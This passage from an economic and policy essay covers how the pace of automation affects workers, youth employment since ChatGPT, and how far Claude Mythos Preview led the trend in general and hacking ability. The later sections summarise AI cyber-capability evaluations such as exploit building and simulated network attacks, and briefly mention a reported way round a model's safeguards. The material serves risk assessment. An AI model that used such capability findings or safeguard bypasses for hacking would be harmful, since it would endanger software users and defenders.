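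Speed also matters when retraining places are limited. Levy Yeyati (2026), in *Too Fast to Adjust*, models AI adoption in an economy where the retraining system for displaced workers has a fixed capacity. Two economies can end with the same amount of automation, but in the faster one more workers become discouraged and leave the workforce for good. As an invented example, suppose that a region will lose 1,200 jobs and its colleges can retrain 100 people a year. If the losses take 12 years, nobody waits. If they take 3 years, 900 people are still waiting at the end, and the last of them waits another 9 years. The region loses the same number of jobs either way, so the harm from waiting is due to speed alone. Levy Yeyati's result comes from a model, and how well it applies depends on how fixed retraining capacity really is.

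### When slowing a change raises welfare

Lehr and Restrepo ask whether a government should deliberately slow such a change. In their model, each group of similar jobs is an "island". A machine or a foreign supplier becomes able to do the work of some islands at a falling cost, and wages there fall with that cost. Workers leave those islands gradually, as they find other jobs or learn new skills. Everybody is better off in the end, but workers who have not yet left are poorer in the meantime. The government can tax the new technology and share the revenue equally.

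A temporary tax helps under three conditions. People stuck in the disrupted jobs must need an extra dollar more than the average person does, using less of the technology must keep their wages up, and many of them must still be stuck. For one disrupted occupation, and leaving out a matching term for workers elsewhere, the formula for the best tax is:

**tax = (wages of people still in the job ÷ spending on the technology) × (extra value of a dollar to them) × (percentage fall in their wage when use of the technology rises by 1%)**

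In an invented occupation, the remaining workers earn $100 million a year, and employers spend $50 million on the machine that competes with them. A dollar is worth 30% more to these workers than to the average person, and each 1% rise in the machine's use lowers their wage by 0.1%. The best tax on the machine is the ratio of wages to machine spending, which is 2, times 0.3 times 0.1, or 6%. Once half the workers have left and spending on the machine has doubled, the same calculation gives 1.5%. The best tax falls as workers leave because fewer remain for it to help.

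A small tax does little harm to output because the purchases it prevents are the ones where the machine was barely cheaper than the worker. Lehr and Restrepo calculate that the best tax on the automation of routine jobs in the United States was 7.5% to 10% between 1985 and 1995, followed by a gradual phase-out, and that the best tax on Chinese imports was 5% to 10% between 1991 and 2000. If workers can save, the best policy holds back the change completely for 4 to 5 years, giving them time to build up savings and start moving before their wages fall.

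The benefits of a tax differ a lot between the two cases. Without one, workers affected by the automation of routine jobs lost the equivalent of 1% to 3% of their consumption, and the tax would have turned that loss into a gain of up to 1%. Workers affected by Chinese imports lost 9.5% to 12%, and the best tax would have reduced the loss only to somewhat below 9%.

The argument for taxing the technology holds only if the government can't simply pay the people who lose out. In practice, it is hard to tell who lost a job to imports and who lost it for an ordinary reason. The United States has a programme for workers displaced by trade, but its payments rose by less than one cent for every dollar of income that such workers lost.

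This is not an argument for slowing technological progress. When Lehr and Restrepo made the technology improve 50% more slowly, welfare fell by 0.42% in the automation case and 0.05% in the import case, even with no taxes in place. Slower improvement makes every use of the technology more expensive, including the most valuable ones, and raises no revenue to redistribute. Postponing the release of an AI model is similar, since the delay raises no money for the workers it protects.

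A sudden release might still be an exception. Lehr and Restrepo show that faster progress is good even without a tax if the affected workers' consumption does not fall far behind, they can move to other work quickly, and the technology improves slowly at first. A capability jump would break the last condition, and their estimates suggest that workers don't move quickly. The technology did start slowly in the two American cases, so the calculation that slowing it would have done harm doesn't settle what to do about a jump.

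Lehr and Restrepo's third case, Colombia's trade reform, is closer to a sudden release. Colombia cut its average effective tariffs by 45 percentage points between 1990 and 1992, which suddenly let in foreign goods that had existed for years. Lehr and Restrepo calculate that the best policy would have kept tariffs at a quarter of their original level as late as 2000. The fast cut would have been best only if about 20% of the affected workers could change industry each year, and they estimate that about 3% could. The Colombian government had planned a gradual reform but sped it up because it feared that firms would not believe in a gradual one and that opponents might stop it halfway. The model includes neither concern.

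### Speed apart from size

To isolate the effect of speed, one would compare a fast change with a slow change of the same size. Feigenbaum and Gross compare cities that switched with cities that had not, so their main estimates show the effect of losing a set of jobs abruptly, and not how much of the harm came from the abruptness. Larger cities offer a partial test, because they switched one telephone exchange at a time. There, too, young women's employment did not fall. For new entrants, then, it seems to have mattered little whether the jobs went in one night or over several years. (That check compared 1910 with 1940, so it would miss a few bad years in between.)

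Speed probably mattered more to the women already at the switchboards. Preparing an exchange for automation took two to three years, and up to 40% of operators left each year. At that rate, if the company had stopped hiring permanent staff three years before an exchange switched over, only 22% of the operators would have remained. AT&T expected to need at least 20% afterwards in large cities, so it could have avoided almost all dismissals there. With one year's notice, 60% would have remained. These figures assume that all operators were equally likely to leave, but the older women tended to stay, so they would have needed help however long the notice was.

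Chinese imports took more than a decade to reach their peak and did more lasting damage than telephone cutovers that took minutes. Much of the difference must come from size and concentration. A cutover removed about 2% of young women's jobs in a city, and offices and restaurants were hiring. A furniture town could lose its main industry while other employers nearby were hiring few people. Extra warning alone would have achieved little, because at a rate of 1.8% a year, only about a sixth of the affected workers would have moved to safer jobs after ten years.

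The table gives the timing of the cases in months. For the telephone cases, the buffer is the two to three years of preparation in each city, when the machines already worked elsewhere and the public knew the change was coming. For imports, the buffer is the period from 1991 to 2001, which is a generous estimate of the warning time because few people in 1991 could have known how large the surge would be.

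| Group | Warning time | Buffer | Start delay + work time | Exposed period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operators already employed | 0 | 24–36 | longer than the buffer | not over by the next census |
| Young women entering work later | 0 | 24–36 | no longer than the buffer | about 0 |
| Workers in import-exposed areas | about 120 | 0 | more than 336 | more than 216 |

The young women had not yet committed to an occupation and could choose one knowing that the switchboard jobs had gone, though they did not retrain faster than the operators.

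### Whether AI will resemble either case

There is good reason not to expect AI's losses to fall in the same geographic pattern as those of the China shock. Foreign competition closes whole factories in particular towns, and shops there lose customers too. AI takes over tasks inside jobs spread across the country, so it may not concentrate the damage in that way. But trade is not the only cause of such damage. Autor and colleagues found that the decline of coal mining since the 1980s had effects of the same kind, though not of the same size.

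Employers may also adopt AI much more slowly than its developers release it. Inventors first produced automatic telephone switching machines in the 1880s, but the last Bell exchange didn't switch to them until 1978. Feigenbaum and Gross (2023), in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, explain that nearly everything else AT&T did depended on how operators handled calls, so the company had to reorganise around the machines before it could use them. Workers across the country therefore had decades to adjust to a technology that reached each small city overnight, because it was hard to adopt and not because anybody had decided to protect them. A capable AI model needs no new wiring, but a firm may still have to reorganise many connected jobs before it can remove one of them. Employment data since 2022 should help show how quickly employers are doing so.

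The objection I find most serious runs the other way, and makes both cases look too hopeful.

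## Jobs since ChatGPT

Automatic telephone exchanges replaced one occupation, and nearby offices and restaurants hired the young women who would otherwise have become operators. A chatbot can do part of the work in many occupations at once, including office work. Graduates who can't get into one of these occupations may find that similar ones are hiring less too, in which case the earlier cases would lead us to expect too good an outcome.

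Four years of employment records allow a first check of whether a sudden release causes a sudden labour shock. ChatGPT became available to everybody on a single day in November 2022, so any such shock should appear soon afterwards. Records from the United States, Canada, France and Denmark show no general fall in employment. They do show young people gradually losing ground over several years in the occupations best suited to AI, and economists dispute how much of that AI caused.

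### How economists measure exposure

A payroll record gives a job title and a salary but contains nothing about AI, so economists first score each occupation for exposure, meaning how much of its work AI could do or speed up. The most common scores come from Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *GPTs are GPTs*. They started from O*NET, an American government database that breaks each occupation into tasks. Human raters and GPT-4 then judged whether a language model could halve the time each task takes without making the result worse. A task counts fully if the model alone could do this, and half if it would need extra software. Leaving aside the weighting of core and minor tasks, the score is:

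**exposure = (tasks a model alone could halve + ½ × tasks it could halve with extra software) ÷ all tasks**

A hypothetical insurance clerk has 20 tasks. A model alone could halve the time for 8 of them, and could do the same for another 6 only with extra software. Those 6 count half, so the clerk's exposure is (8 + 3) ÷ 20, or 0.55.

Such a score describes what a model could do in principle, so an occupation can score highly even if nobody in it uses AI. The Anthropic Economic Index comes closer to measuring real use because it draws on people's requests to Anthropic's Claude models. It estimates how many requests relate to each task, and separates requests where a person hands the task over from those where the person works through it with the model.

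### Young workers on American payrolls

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used records from ADP, a large payroll company. Their main sample covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees each month, at firms that appear in the records every month from January 2021 to June 2026. They found no widespread loss of jobs. Employment in the sample grew by about 6% between November 2022 and June 2026, and by 4% even in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI.

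Workers aged 22 to 25 did worse. Their employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and rose by about 10% in the other three. Brynjolfsson and colleagues put the gap at 19%, which is how far young workers' employment in the exposed group fell relative to the other group. Older workers had no comparable gap.

The gap was 15% in July 2025, 32 months after ChatGPT's release, and 19% eleven months later. It widened by an average of just under half a percentage point a month in the first period and just over a third of a point in the second. These averages can hide sharp movements. By contrast, the number of young telephone operators fell by at least half as soon as a city switched.

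The gap arose because employers hired fewer young people. Separation rates, which count everyone who leaves a job for any reason, fell in both exposed and less exposed occupations. In the telephone case, by contrast, the women already working at the switchboards suffered most, and newcomers found other work. Some newcomers have found other work this time too. Growth in less exposed occupations made up for most of the loss, and total employment at ages 22 to 25 fell by only 1.9%. But employment grew in every older age group, by as much as 11%. The most exposed two-fifths of occupations had supplied about 57% of jobs for people aged 22 to 25, whereas telephone companies had employed about 2% of working women, so other occupations have far more people to absorb this time.

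The best evidence that AI plays some part comes from the usage data. Brynjolfsson and colleagues included automating use, collaborative use and overall use in one calculation. Young workers' employment was about 10% lower for each standard deviation of extra automating use in an occupation. Collaborative use had no clear effect on young workers and was associated with slightly higher employment among workers over 40. A general slump in hiring would not easily explain this pattern.

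### Other explanations for the gap

Many other things changed in the early 2020s. American interest rates began to rise in March 2022, remote work spread, and the pandemic disrupted schooling. Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for these changes by comparing occupations that are similar in the relevant respect. The table shows how far employment growth among 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell short of that in the least exposed fifth, for firms present since 2018.

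| Adjustment | Shortfall, percentage points | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9 | ±7 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 | ±8 |
| Remote work | 15.2 | ±9 |
| Share of college graduates | 9.1 | ±10 |
| All three | 8.0 | ±11 |

Interest rates make almost no difference, because the occupations that respond to them most, such as construction, tend to have low AI exposure. The measure of that response is imperfect, since it comes from rate changes before 2020 and mostly reflects goods-producing industries. The gap also kept widening after rates had levelled off and begun to fall, which is a better argument against interest rates as the explanation.

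Education is harder to rule out as a cause. Adjusting for the share of graduates halves the shortfall. But no occupation in the least exposed fifth has more than 35% graduates, and language models are best at the kind of written, teachable knowledge that a degree provides, so the adjustment may remove either a rival cause or part of AI's own effect. The shortfall one could reasonably blame on AI therefore ranges from about 18 points down to 9 or fewer.

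The pandemic also distorts the starting point. Exposed occupations gained about 13 points on the least exposed in 2020 and have since lost about 30. The first 13 points of that loss reversed the 2020 gain. The other 17 took exposed occupations below their relative position in 2018 and 2019, so a return to normal doesn't explain them.

The largest doubt is whether the ADP sample represents the whole country. It shows a shortfall of 13.2 points between 2022 and 2024, while the American Community Survey, which is national, shows only 2.2 points, with a margin of error that includes zero. ADP's clients are larger than average and employ more people in exposed occupations, so the national effect on the young could be much smaller than the headline figure. However, Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite government administrative records with a similar pattern by age and industry. They warn readers to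 treat all their results as descriptions, not as estimates of what AI caused.

The Yale Budget Lab, a policy research centre, studied the whole economy in *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (2025). Gimbel, Kinder and colleagues calculated the share of workers who would have to change occupation to restore the mix of jobs in a starting month. For example, if clerks fell from 10% to 8% of all workers and nurses rose from 5% to 7%, the share would be 2%. In the 33 months after ChatGPT's release, the mix of jobs changed only about one percentage point more than it had over the same length of time when the internet was spreading, and part of the faster change had begun in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. A measure this broad could easily miss trouble confined to workers in their early twenties, who make up less than a tenth of the ADP sample.

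### France, Canada and Denmark

*Generative AI* (2026), a study by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues for the Banque de France, France's central bank, also found the change in hiring. It used a language model to score how exposed each occupation's tasks are to AI, allowing for the expertise, physical presence and human contact they need. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* reports that between November 2022 and March 2026, permanent hires of people aged 21 to 29 fell by 28% in the most exposed occupations and by 7.5% in the least exposed. Employers now make about 75,000 fewer such hires a year in the exposed occupations.

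Fewer people also left. Permanent contracts ended 23% less often among young workers in the most exposed occupations, against 6% less often in the least exposed. Suppose an employer with 100 young staff used to lose 20 a year and hire 20 to replace them. With changes as large as those in France, about 15 would leave and 14 would arrive. The staff would shrink by roughly one person a year, but a young applicant would find more than a quarter fewer openings. This offset between hiring and departures may be why Bergeaud and colleagues found no significant difference in total employment between firms that use AI intensively and other firms.

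Mehdi and Frenette (2026) found in *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence*, a Statistics Canada study, that employment generally grew between November 2022 and December 2025 regardless of an occupation's exposure to AI. They caution that some of the trends began before AI was widely available, and that the end of the pandemic, rapid demographic change and trade tensions with the United States may explain later ones. A newer Statistics Canada study, described in MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*, reached a similar conclusion about youth hiring, which also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI.

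That has ordinary causes. *The Weakest Link*, from the Canadian research institute CSLS, points out that many young Canadians work as cashiers or shelf stockers, and vacancies in such jobs have fallen more sharply than elsewhere. But hiring is also a problem in Canada's exposed occupations. The Bank of Canada found that the risk of unemployment in them has risen since 2019, mainly because people without work take longer to find it. Workers in more and less exposed occupations lost or left their jobs at about the same rates.

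Most of these comparisons rest on what AI could do in an occupation, but *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025) measured which workers were using it. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed about 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations in late 2023 and 2024, and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. They found no measurable effect of chatbots on pay or hours in any of the occupations, and the margin of error rules out average effects larger than 1%. Users reported saving about 3% of their working time, which leaves employers little room to cut jobs.

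Of these studies, the Danish one has the strongest design for identifying cause. It is the weakest on young people because it mainly follows people who already have jobs, so it provides little evidence about applicants whom employers never hired. It also ends in 2024, before AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, were much use at work.

### Why a release may not set the pace

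Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor offer the strongest reason to doubt that a sudden release leaves workers less time to adapt. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they separate the invention of a method, the building of useful applications, and adoption by people and organisations, which is usually the slowest. Their main historical example is electricity. Factory owners gained little by replacing a steam engine with an electric motor. The large gains came decades later, when they had rebuilt their factories around many small motors and changed how they organised and trained their workers. By "normal", Narayanan and Kapoor mean that AI is like electricity, which changed nearly everything but took a long time to do it.

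This affects the calculation of the exposed period, which treats the adaptation buffer as ending when an ability becomes widely available. A new model cannot replace a clerk on that date, because the employer first has to buy it, trust it with the firm's records and reassign the clerk's remaining duties. For jobs, the months this takes act as extra buffer. In the invented case where a jump left 8 exposed months, the harmful period would fall to zero if a typical employer needed at least 8 months to reorganise.

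Adoption figures mostly support them. Genre and Parpais (2026) report a Banque de France survey of some 7,000 French firms, about 40 months after ChatGPT's release. Of firms with 20 or more staff, 67% used generative AI, a much faster uptake than that of automatic telephone switching, which took decades. But only 31% of the firms using it, or about a fifth of all firms that size, had seen productivity gains. The main obstacle firms named most often, at 38%, was that they could not think of uses for it. Adoption has also varied between countries with access to the same products. In a survey of 4,968 firms in twelve euro-area countries, Banque de France's *An AI Adoption Gap Among French Firms?* (2026) found significantly lower adoption in France, which neither firm size nor industry explained.

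The argument is weakest on hiring. An employer has to reorganise before it can do without a clerk, but it can leave a junior post empty at once because it expects AI to do the work in two years. French firms told Genre and Parpais that they expected AI to reduce employment moderately over the next three years. If such expectations affect hiring, an alarming release could hurt young applicants long before the technology has spread. That would also explain why French hiring fell so far when so few firms had gained anything from AI. But ordinary caution in a weak economy would reduce hiring in much the same way, and the French data can't show which was responsible.

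The case looks worse on the four quantities than the damage so far would suggest. People had 29 months of warning from GPT-3 but no buffer when ChatGPT arrived. Young workers in exposed occupations are still falling behind after four years, and the exposed period stands at 48 months with no end date. Most workers have suffered little harm in that time because employers have been slow to use the AI they could buy.

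### More code and not many more programs

AI adoption has gone furthest in software. INSEE (2026), the French statistics office, reports that employment in computer programming has fallen over the past two years in France and the United States, while the industry's value added has risen. Weak demand would normally lower both, so this looks more like fewer people producing more.

Even in software development, most of the extra speed from AI does not reach customers. Demirer, Musolff and Yang, whose work MIT Sloan described in *AI boosts worker productivity* (September 2026), found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match.

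A simple calculation gives one possible reason. Somebody has to decide what to build, test it, review it and fix what breaks, and AI may have sped up only the coding. If coding is a share *c* of the work and becomes 2.8 times as fast, which is what a 180% rise amounts to, then:

**growth factor for releases = 1 ÷ ((1 − c) + c ÷ 2.8)**

The factor is 1.3, as Demirer and colleagues found, when *c*, the share of the work that is coding, is about 36%. At that share, even a model that wrote code instantly would raise releases by only 56%, because the other 64% of the work would take as long as before. A large jump in coding capability would then have a modest effect on the software people can use. But the calculation assumes that every release needs the same amount of work, and programmers may instead be putting more code into each one.

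Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Narayanan returned to the question in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), after a year of very rapid progress. They call AI transformative, expect its abilities to keep improving quickly and take seriously the prospect of AI automating AI research. They still argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on capability, and they describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. The software figures fit this well, since a computer can check whether code passes its tests but not whether anybody needs the program. The researchers want institutional reform and consider society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI's risks.

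### How slow adoption could end

The usual reply is that past delays came from tools that required firms to reorganise, and that a good enough agent would require very little of this. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that fitting an ordinary chatbot into a firm's work takes months of tedious effort. He thought an agent that could use the firm's existing software, read its messages and take instructions from a manager would fit in much as a new remote employee does. He expected such agents to arrive before firms had finished fitting in the weaker systems, so that the economic effect would come in something like a jump.

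Years of small effects are weak evidence that the next effect will be small, as the software calculation illustrates. If agents could also do the other 64% of the work 2.8 times as fast, releases would jump from 30% above their old level to 180% above it, without a gradual rise in between to serve as a warning.

Agents should help firms that could not find a use for a chatbot, but they worsen the data, privacy and ethical concerns that French firms are more likely than others in the euro area to name as barriers. An agent needs wider access to a firm's records, and its mistakes can do more damage. I therefore expect the delay to end first in firms with few legal duties and work that is easy to check, and much later in hospitals and banks.

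The clearest early sign of such a change would be a rise in separations among experienced workers in exposed occupations, since adoption has so far mostly hurt people looking for a first job. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite one study with suggestive evidence of more layoffs among exposed graduates in California, but separations in their own data have fallen. They publish regularly updated indicators, so economists can also check whether the gap for young workers widens abruptly within months of a major AI release. In software, releases rising well beyond 56% would suggest that AI had begun to speed up work other than coding.

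The records would also have to include new firms. A company that starts with agents has no old routines to change, so it could be using them years before its established rivals. Brynjolfsson and colleagues mention recent evidence that startups built around AI have smaller and more senior staffs, but their main sample leaves such companies out because it includes only firms that existed in January 2021.

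## How far ahead Claude Mythos Preview was, and for how long

Slow adoption protects software defenders much less than it protects workers, so defenders need to know how far a new model is above the trend and how soon everybody else will have the same ability. Researchers have measured both unusually thoroughly for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026 and released only to the partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for securing important software.

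### One score from 41 benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks, and it tells researchers little once the best models get nearly all of them right. To follow progress for longer than any one test allows, Epoch AI combines 41 benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The method, item response theory, comes from educational testing, where examiners use it to compare students who sat different exams. As Epoch AI explains, it estimates the ability of every model and the difficulty of every benchmark together, using this relationship:

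**expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (ability − difficulty)))**

A model scores 50% on a benchmark whose difficulty equals the model's ability. A benchmark's slope is how sharply it separates models whose ability is near its difficulty. In Epoch AI's example, two benchmarks both have a difficulty of 145.4. A model with an ability of 150 should score 72% on the one with a slope of 0.21 and 59% on the one with a slope of 0.08.

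The scale's units are arbitrary, so Epoch AI defined them by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150. Epoch AI estimates that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Models without this ability had been improving by 6 points a year.

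The formula also makes the ability of very strong models hard to estimate. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.21, going from 50% to 51% takes about 0.2 points of ability, or five days on the current trend. Going from 98% to 99% takes about 3.4 points, or nearly three months. If a model gets almost everything right, a few lucky or unlucky answers can move its estimated date by about three months.

### Six months of progress in two

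Anthropic keeps its own version of the index, which draws on about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, so its scores are not comparable with Epoch AI's. In the system card for Mythos Preview, the safety report published with the model, Anthropic checked whether the pace of progress had changed by fitting one straight line to its best models up to a chosen date and a second line after it. It found that progress had sped up by a factor of between 1.86 and 4.3, depending on the date chosen. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an article on the jump, gives the slopes for two of these dates.

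| Break placed at | Points a year before | Points a year after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 |

The second ratio is so high because the later line covers only two months and two models. An early break spreads the gain from Mythos Preview over more than four months. Neither slope is a good forecast, and the size of the jump in points is more useful for estimating lost time.

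The same article reads the scores off Anthropic's graph as roughly 153 for Opus 4.6 and 161 for Mythos Preview. At the old pace of 15.7 points a year, a gain of 8 points takes about six months (8 ÷ 15.7 = 0.51 years). A security team that relied on this trend when Opus 4.6 came out on 5 February would have expected a model as strong as Mythos Preview in early August. It arrived on 7 April, so the team had about two months of warning instead of six.

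Other calculations give somewhat larger losses. When Anthropic released Opus 4.7 on 16 April, it fitted a line through the scores of its eight leading models up to Opus 4.6. The line rises 13.6 points a year, and Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above it, a lead of about five months. *How good is Mythos?*, a sceptical analysis from May, puts the lead on Anthropic's scale at five to seven months. All these numbers come from one company's scores, and the first depends on two points read by eye.

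### Why the general jump may have been smaller

Anthropic acknowledged that a different reasonable choice of benchmarks could have raised or lowered Mythos Preview's score. Most of the benchmarks it used were also too easy for the model, which widens the margin of error, as explained above. A company may also train harder for the tests it tracks internally, which would raise its scores on its own index more than on anyone else's.

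The comparison with other companies makes a larger difference. *How good is Mythos?* used Epoch AI's published code and the available results to estimate Mythos Preview's score on the public index at 160.4 or 161.5, depending on the benchmarks included. That is one to two months ahead of the trend for all companies, though the lower estimate could be from one month behind the trend to nearly four months ahead.

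Some of the difference comes from Anthropic's previous model, Opus 4.6, which scores 155.0 on Epoch AI's index, about two points below the all-company trend on its release date. Part of Anthropic's jump was therefore catching up with its rivals. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro, already available to the public, had scored 158.6 in March. The dates also make Mythos Preview look further ahead, because the trend uses the public release date for other models but the announcement date for Mythos Preview.

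Later models suggest that Mythos Preview raised capability once without lastingly changing the pace of progress. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026), Anthropic published a chart in which its new public model, Opus 4.7, scored below the restricted Mythos Preview. On Anthropic's index, Opus 4.7 was back on the earlier trend, as was Opus 4.8 in May. This evidence is weaker if Mythos Preview belongs to a larger class of model, as leaked information suggested, because a smaller model would not have inherited all of the gain.

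Mythos 5, the next model of the same class, is a fairer test. In June, Anthropic found that it was above the old line by about as much as Mythos Preview had been, which implies that progress continued at its usual pace from a higher starting point. In July, Opus 5 became the first Opus model above the line. Anthropic scored it at 162.1, compared with 161.3 for Mythos 5, a difference well within the margin of error, and called the overall picture "not conclusive". The company attributes Mythos Preview's gain to human research and has not published the details. One discovery, or one unusually large training run, could produce a step like this without making later models arrive any faster.

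The public got a Mythos-class model on 9 June, when Anthropic released Mythos 5 for general use as Claude Fable 5, with safeguards against its use for hacking. It scored 162.5 on Epoch AI's index, when the trend for that day was 162.0, which put it about two weeks ahead. Epoch AI included Fable 5 when it fitted the trend line, which pulls the line slightly towards the model's score. The public therefore saw hardly any sudden jump in general ability, because Anthropic held the model back until the trend had nearly caught up.

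### A larger jump in hacking

The evidence of a jump is stronger for hacking. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen security benchmarks into a separate index. Most test whether a model can build an exploit, a working way to misuse a known flaw. On that index, Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released on 23 April, was 2 to 3 months ahead.

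A month earlier, *How good is Mythos?* had put Mythos Preview less than one month ahead on hacking and level with GPT-5.5. Epoch AI gives two reasons for the difference. Several early tests used an older internal version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5, rather than the stronger version that Anthropic gave its partners in April. Scores on some benchmarks were also near the maximum, so two models of quite different ability could score about the same. Harder tests released later showed a gap between them. Epoch AI's figure is therefore the better one, although its interval of 3 to 13 months is wide.

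Finding unknown flaws is a different skill from exploiting known ones, and nobody has a good benchmark for it. Epoch AI instead counted the serious flaws that 21 large organisations recorded. The total was 142% above the 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May, just after the first partners got Mythos Preview.

Those partners also had up to $100 million in credits to spend on searching. A rise of 262% means they found about 3.6 times as many flaws as before. If finds grow in proportion to spending, then spending 3.6 times as much on the previous year's models would have produced the same rise. Finds probably grow more slowly than that, since the easy flaws are found first, but without the spending figures nobody can tell how much of the rise came from better models and how much from more spending.

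Some evidence suggests that older models were already good at finding software flaws. The security startup AISLE reports that even small open models can recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic used to demonstrate Mythos Preview. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had already scanned it with several AI tools, and Mythos Preview then found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concludes that Mythos Preview's main advantage in searching for flaws is probably a lower rate of false alarms and better judgment of which flaws are serious. Both save time for the people who check each report.

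### How fast the trend was already moving

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures a model's hacking ability by the length of the security tasks it completes 80% of the time, where length is the estimated time an expert would need. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, that length was 16 minutes. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the institute's estimate of how long this length takes to double fell from 8 months in November 2025 to 4.7 months by February 2026. Removing any single model from the data moved the later estimate only between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

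The revision shortens the expected warning time. Going from 16 minutes to about eight and a half hours takes five doublings, which is 40 months at the November pace and less than 24 at the February pace. A planner using the November pace would have had to bring the expected date forward by more than 16 months before any model had jumped above the trend.

Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat both estimates by a wide margin. AISI can't tell by how much, because only six of the tasks in its test take an expert eight hours or more. With a limit on how much text they could process for each task, Mythos Preview solved all six every time and GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time. Without the limit, models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate the length of task they can complete. AISI does not know whether the two models are an isolated break from the earlier trend or the start of a faster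 one.

AISI also tests models on simulated company networks, where they have to carry an attack through many stages without help. The newer version of Mythos Preview completed the attack on one network in 6 of 10 attempts and on a harder one, which no model had finished before, in 3 of 10. GPT-5.5 completed the attack on the first network in 3 of 10. These networks have no human defenders and no alarms, so the results don't show that either model could successfully attack a well-protected company.

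Even so, defenders had some warning. Opus 4.6, publicly available from February, completed 28 of the first network's 32 steps in its best attempt. A defender who read that result had two months' notice that a model would soon complete all 32, though an average attempt would have looked much less alarming.

### What GPT-5.5 and the open-weight models did to the lead

GPT-5.5 came out 16 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and ended Mythos Preview's lead in general ability. GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.7 on Epoch AI's index, at least as high as the estimates for Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview stayed ahead at building exploits, by about four months of progress. Restricting access to it therefore gave society at most 16 days to adapt to the abilities both models had, and longer only for those GPT-5.5 could not match.

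By late July, Anthropic was selling Opus 5, which came close to Mythos 5 in one exploit-building test. Mythos 5 produced 132 complete exploits, Opus 5 produced 99, and the earlier Opus 4.8 produced 2. Anthropic turned off its safeguards for the test, but ordinary customers get Opus 5 with filters that block harmful hacking requests. As long as those filters work, selling the model does not make its full ability widely available, but they may fail. Aspen Digital, a policy programme, says the US Commerce Department restricted exports of Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June over a reported way round their safeguards, and lifted the restriction on 30 June.

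Nobody can enforce such filters on an open-weight model, so it is safest to date the end of the buffer to when an open-weight model catches up. AISI measured the lag by finding the older closed model that each open one matched. On short security tasks, GLM-5.2, a Chinese model from June 2026, performed about as well as Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On the simulated networks, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. These two comparisons produced the 4-to-7-month lag. In July the Chinese company Moonshot released a stronger model, Kimi K3. Aspen Digital reports that AISI and its American counterpart found it better than GLM-5.2 at hacking but significantly worse than the newest closed models.

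### How long the adaptation buffer was

AISI's lag cannot simply be counted from 7 April, because the closed models in its comparison were on the old trend and Mythos Preview was well above it. If open-weight models continue along the old trend, they have to cover the usual lag and the jump as well:

**adaptation buffer = open-weight lag + size of the jump**

A lag of 4 to 7 months plus a 7-month jump in exploit-building gives a buffer of 11 to 14 months. If open-weight developers reproduce the jump, the buffer shrinks to the 4 to 7 months of lag.

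| Assumption | Buffer in months | Ends |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 already had the ability in question | about 0.5 | 23 April 2026 |
| Open-weight models reproduce the jump | 4–7 | August–November 2026 |
| Open-weight models stay on the old trend | 11–14 | March–June 2027 |
| The same, with a jump of 3 to 13 months | 7–20 | November 2026–December 2027 |

The third row is like the earlier invented case of a jump with restricted access, in which the public loses no time to adapt. In the second row, the same jump brings wide access forward by seven months.

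The public results up to August 2026 aren't enough to tell which row is right. Kimi K3 was still well behind in July, but even the second row doesn't have an open model catching up before August. On general ability, where the jump was small, Kimi K3 scored 157.3. If scores rise 14 points a year, an open-weight model would reach the estimates for Mythos Preview in October or early November, six to seven months after the announcement.

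The true buffer could be shorter than the table suggests. AISI did not try to get the best possible performance out of the open-weight models, so it may have overstated how far behind they were. The lag had also narrowed within a year, and AISI does not know whether it will keep narrowing. Defenders planning in April 2026 could not have known which row of the table would apply. The sensible assumption was four months, because a team that prepared for August would have lost very little if it turned out to have until the following spring.

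## What software defenders did with the time they were given

OpenAI ran the first well-known staged release of a language model in 2019. In February it published a small version of GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, and held back the full version, with 1.5 billion, for fear that people would use it to mass-produce spam and fake news. It released two intermediate versions in May and August and the full one in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then, holding back the full model offered little protection, since two recent computer science graduates had published their own copy of it in August. There was also little the rest of society could do during the nine months, because there was no specific flaw to fix.

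Project Glasswing gave defenders the job of finding and fixing flaws in important software before others had a model like Mythos Preview.

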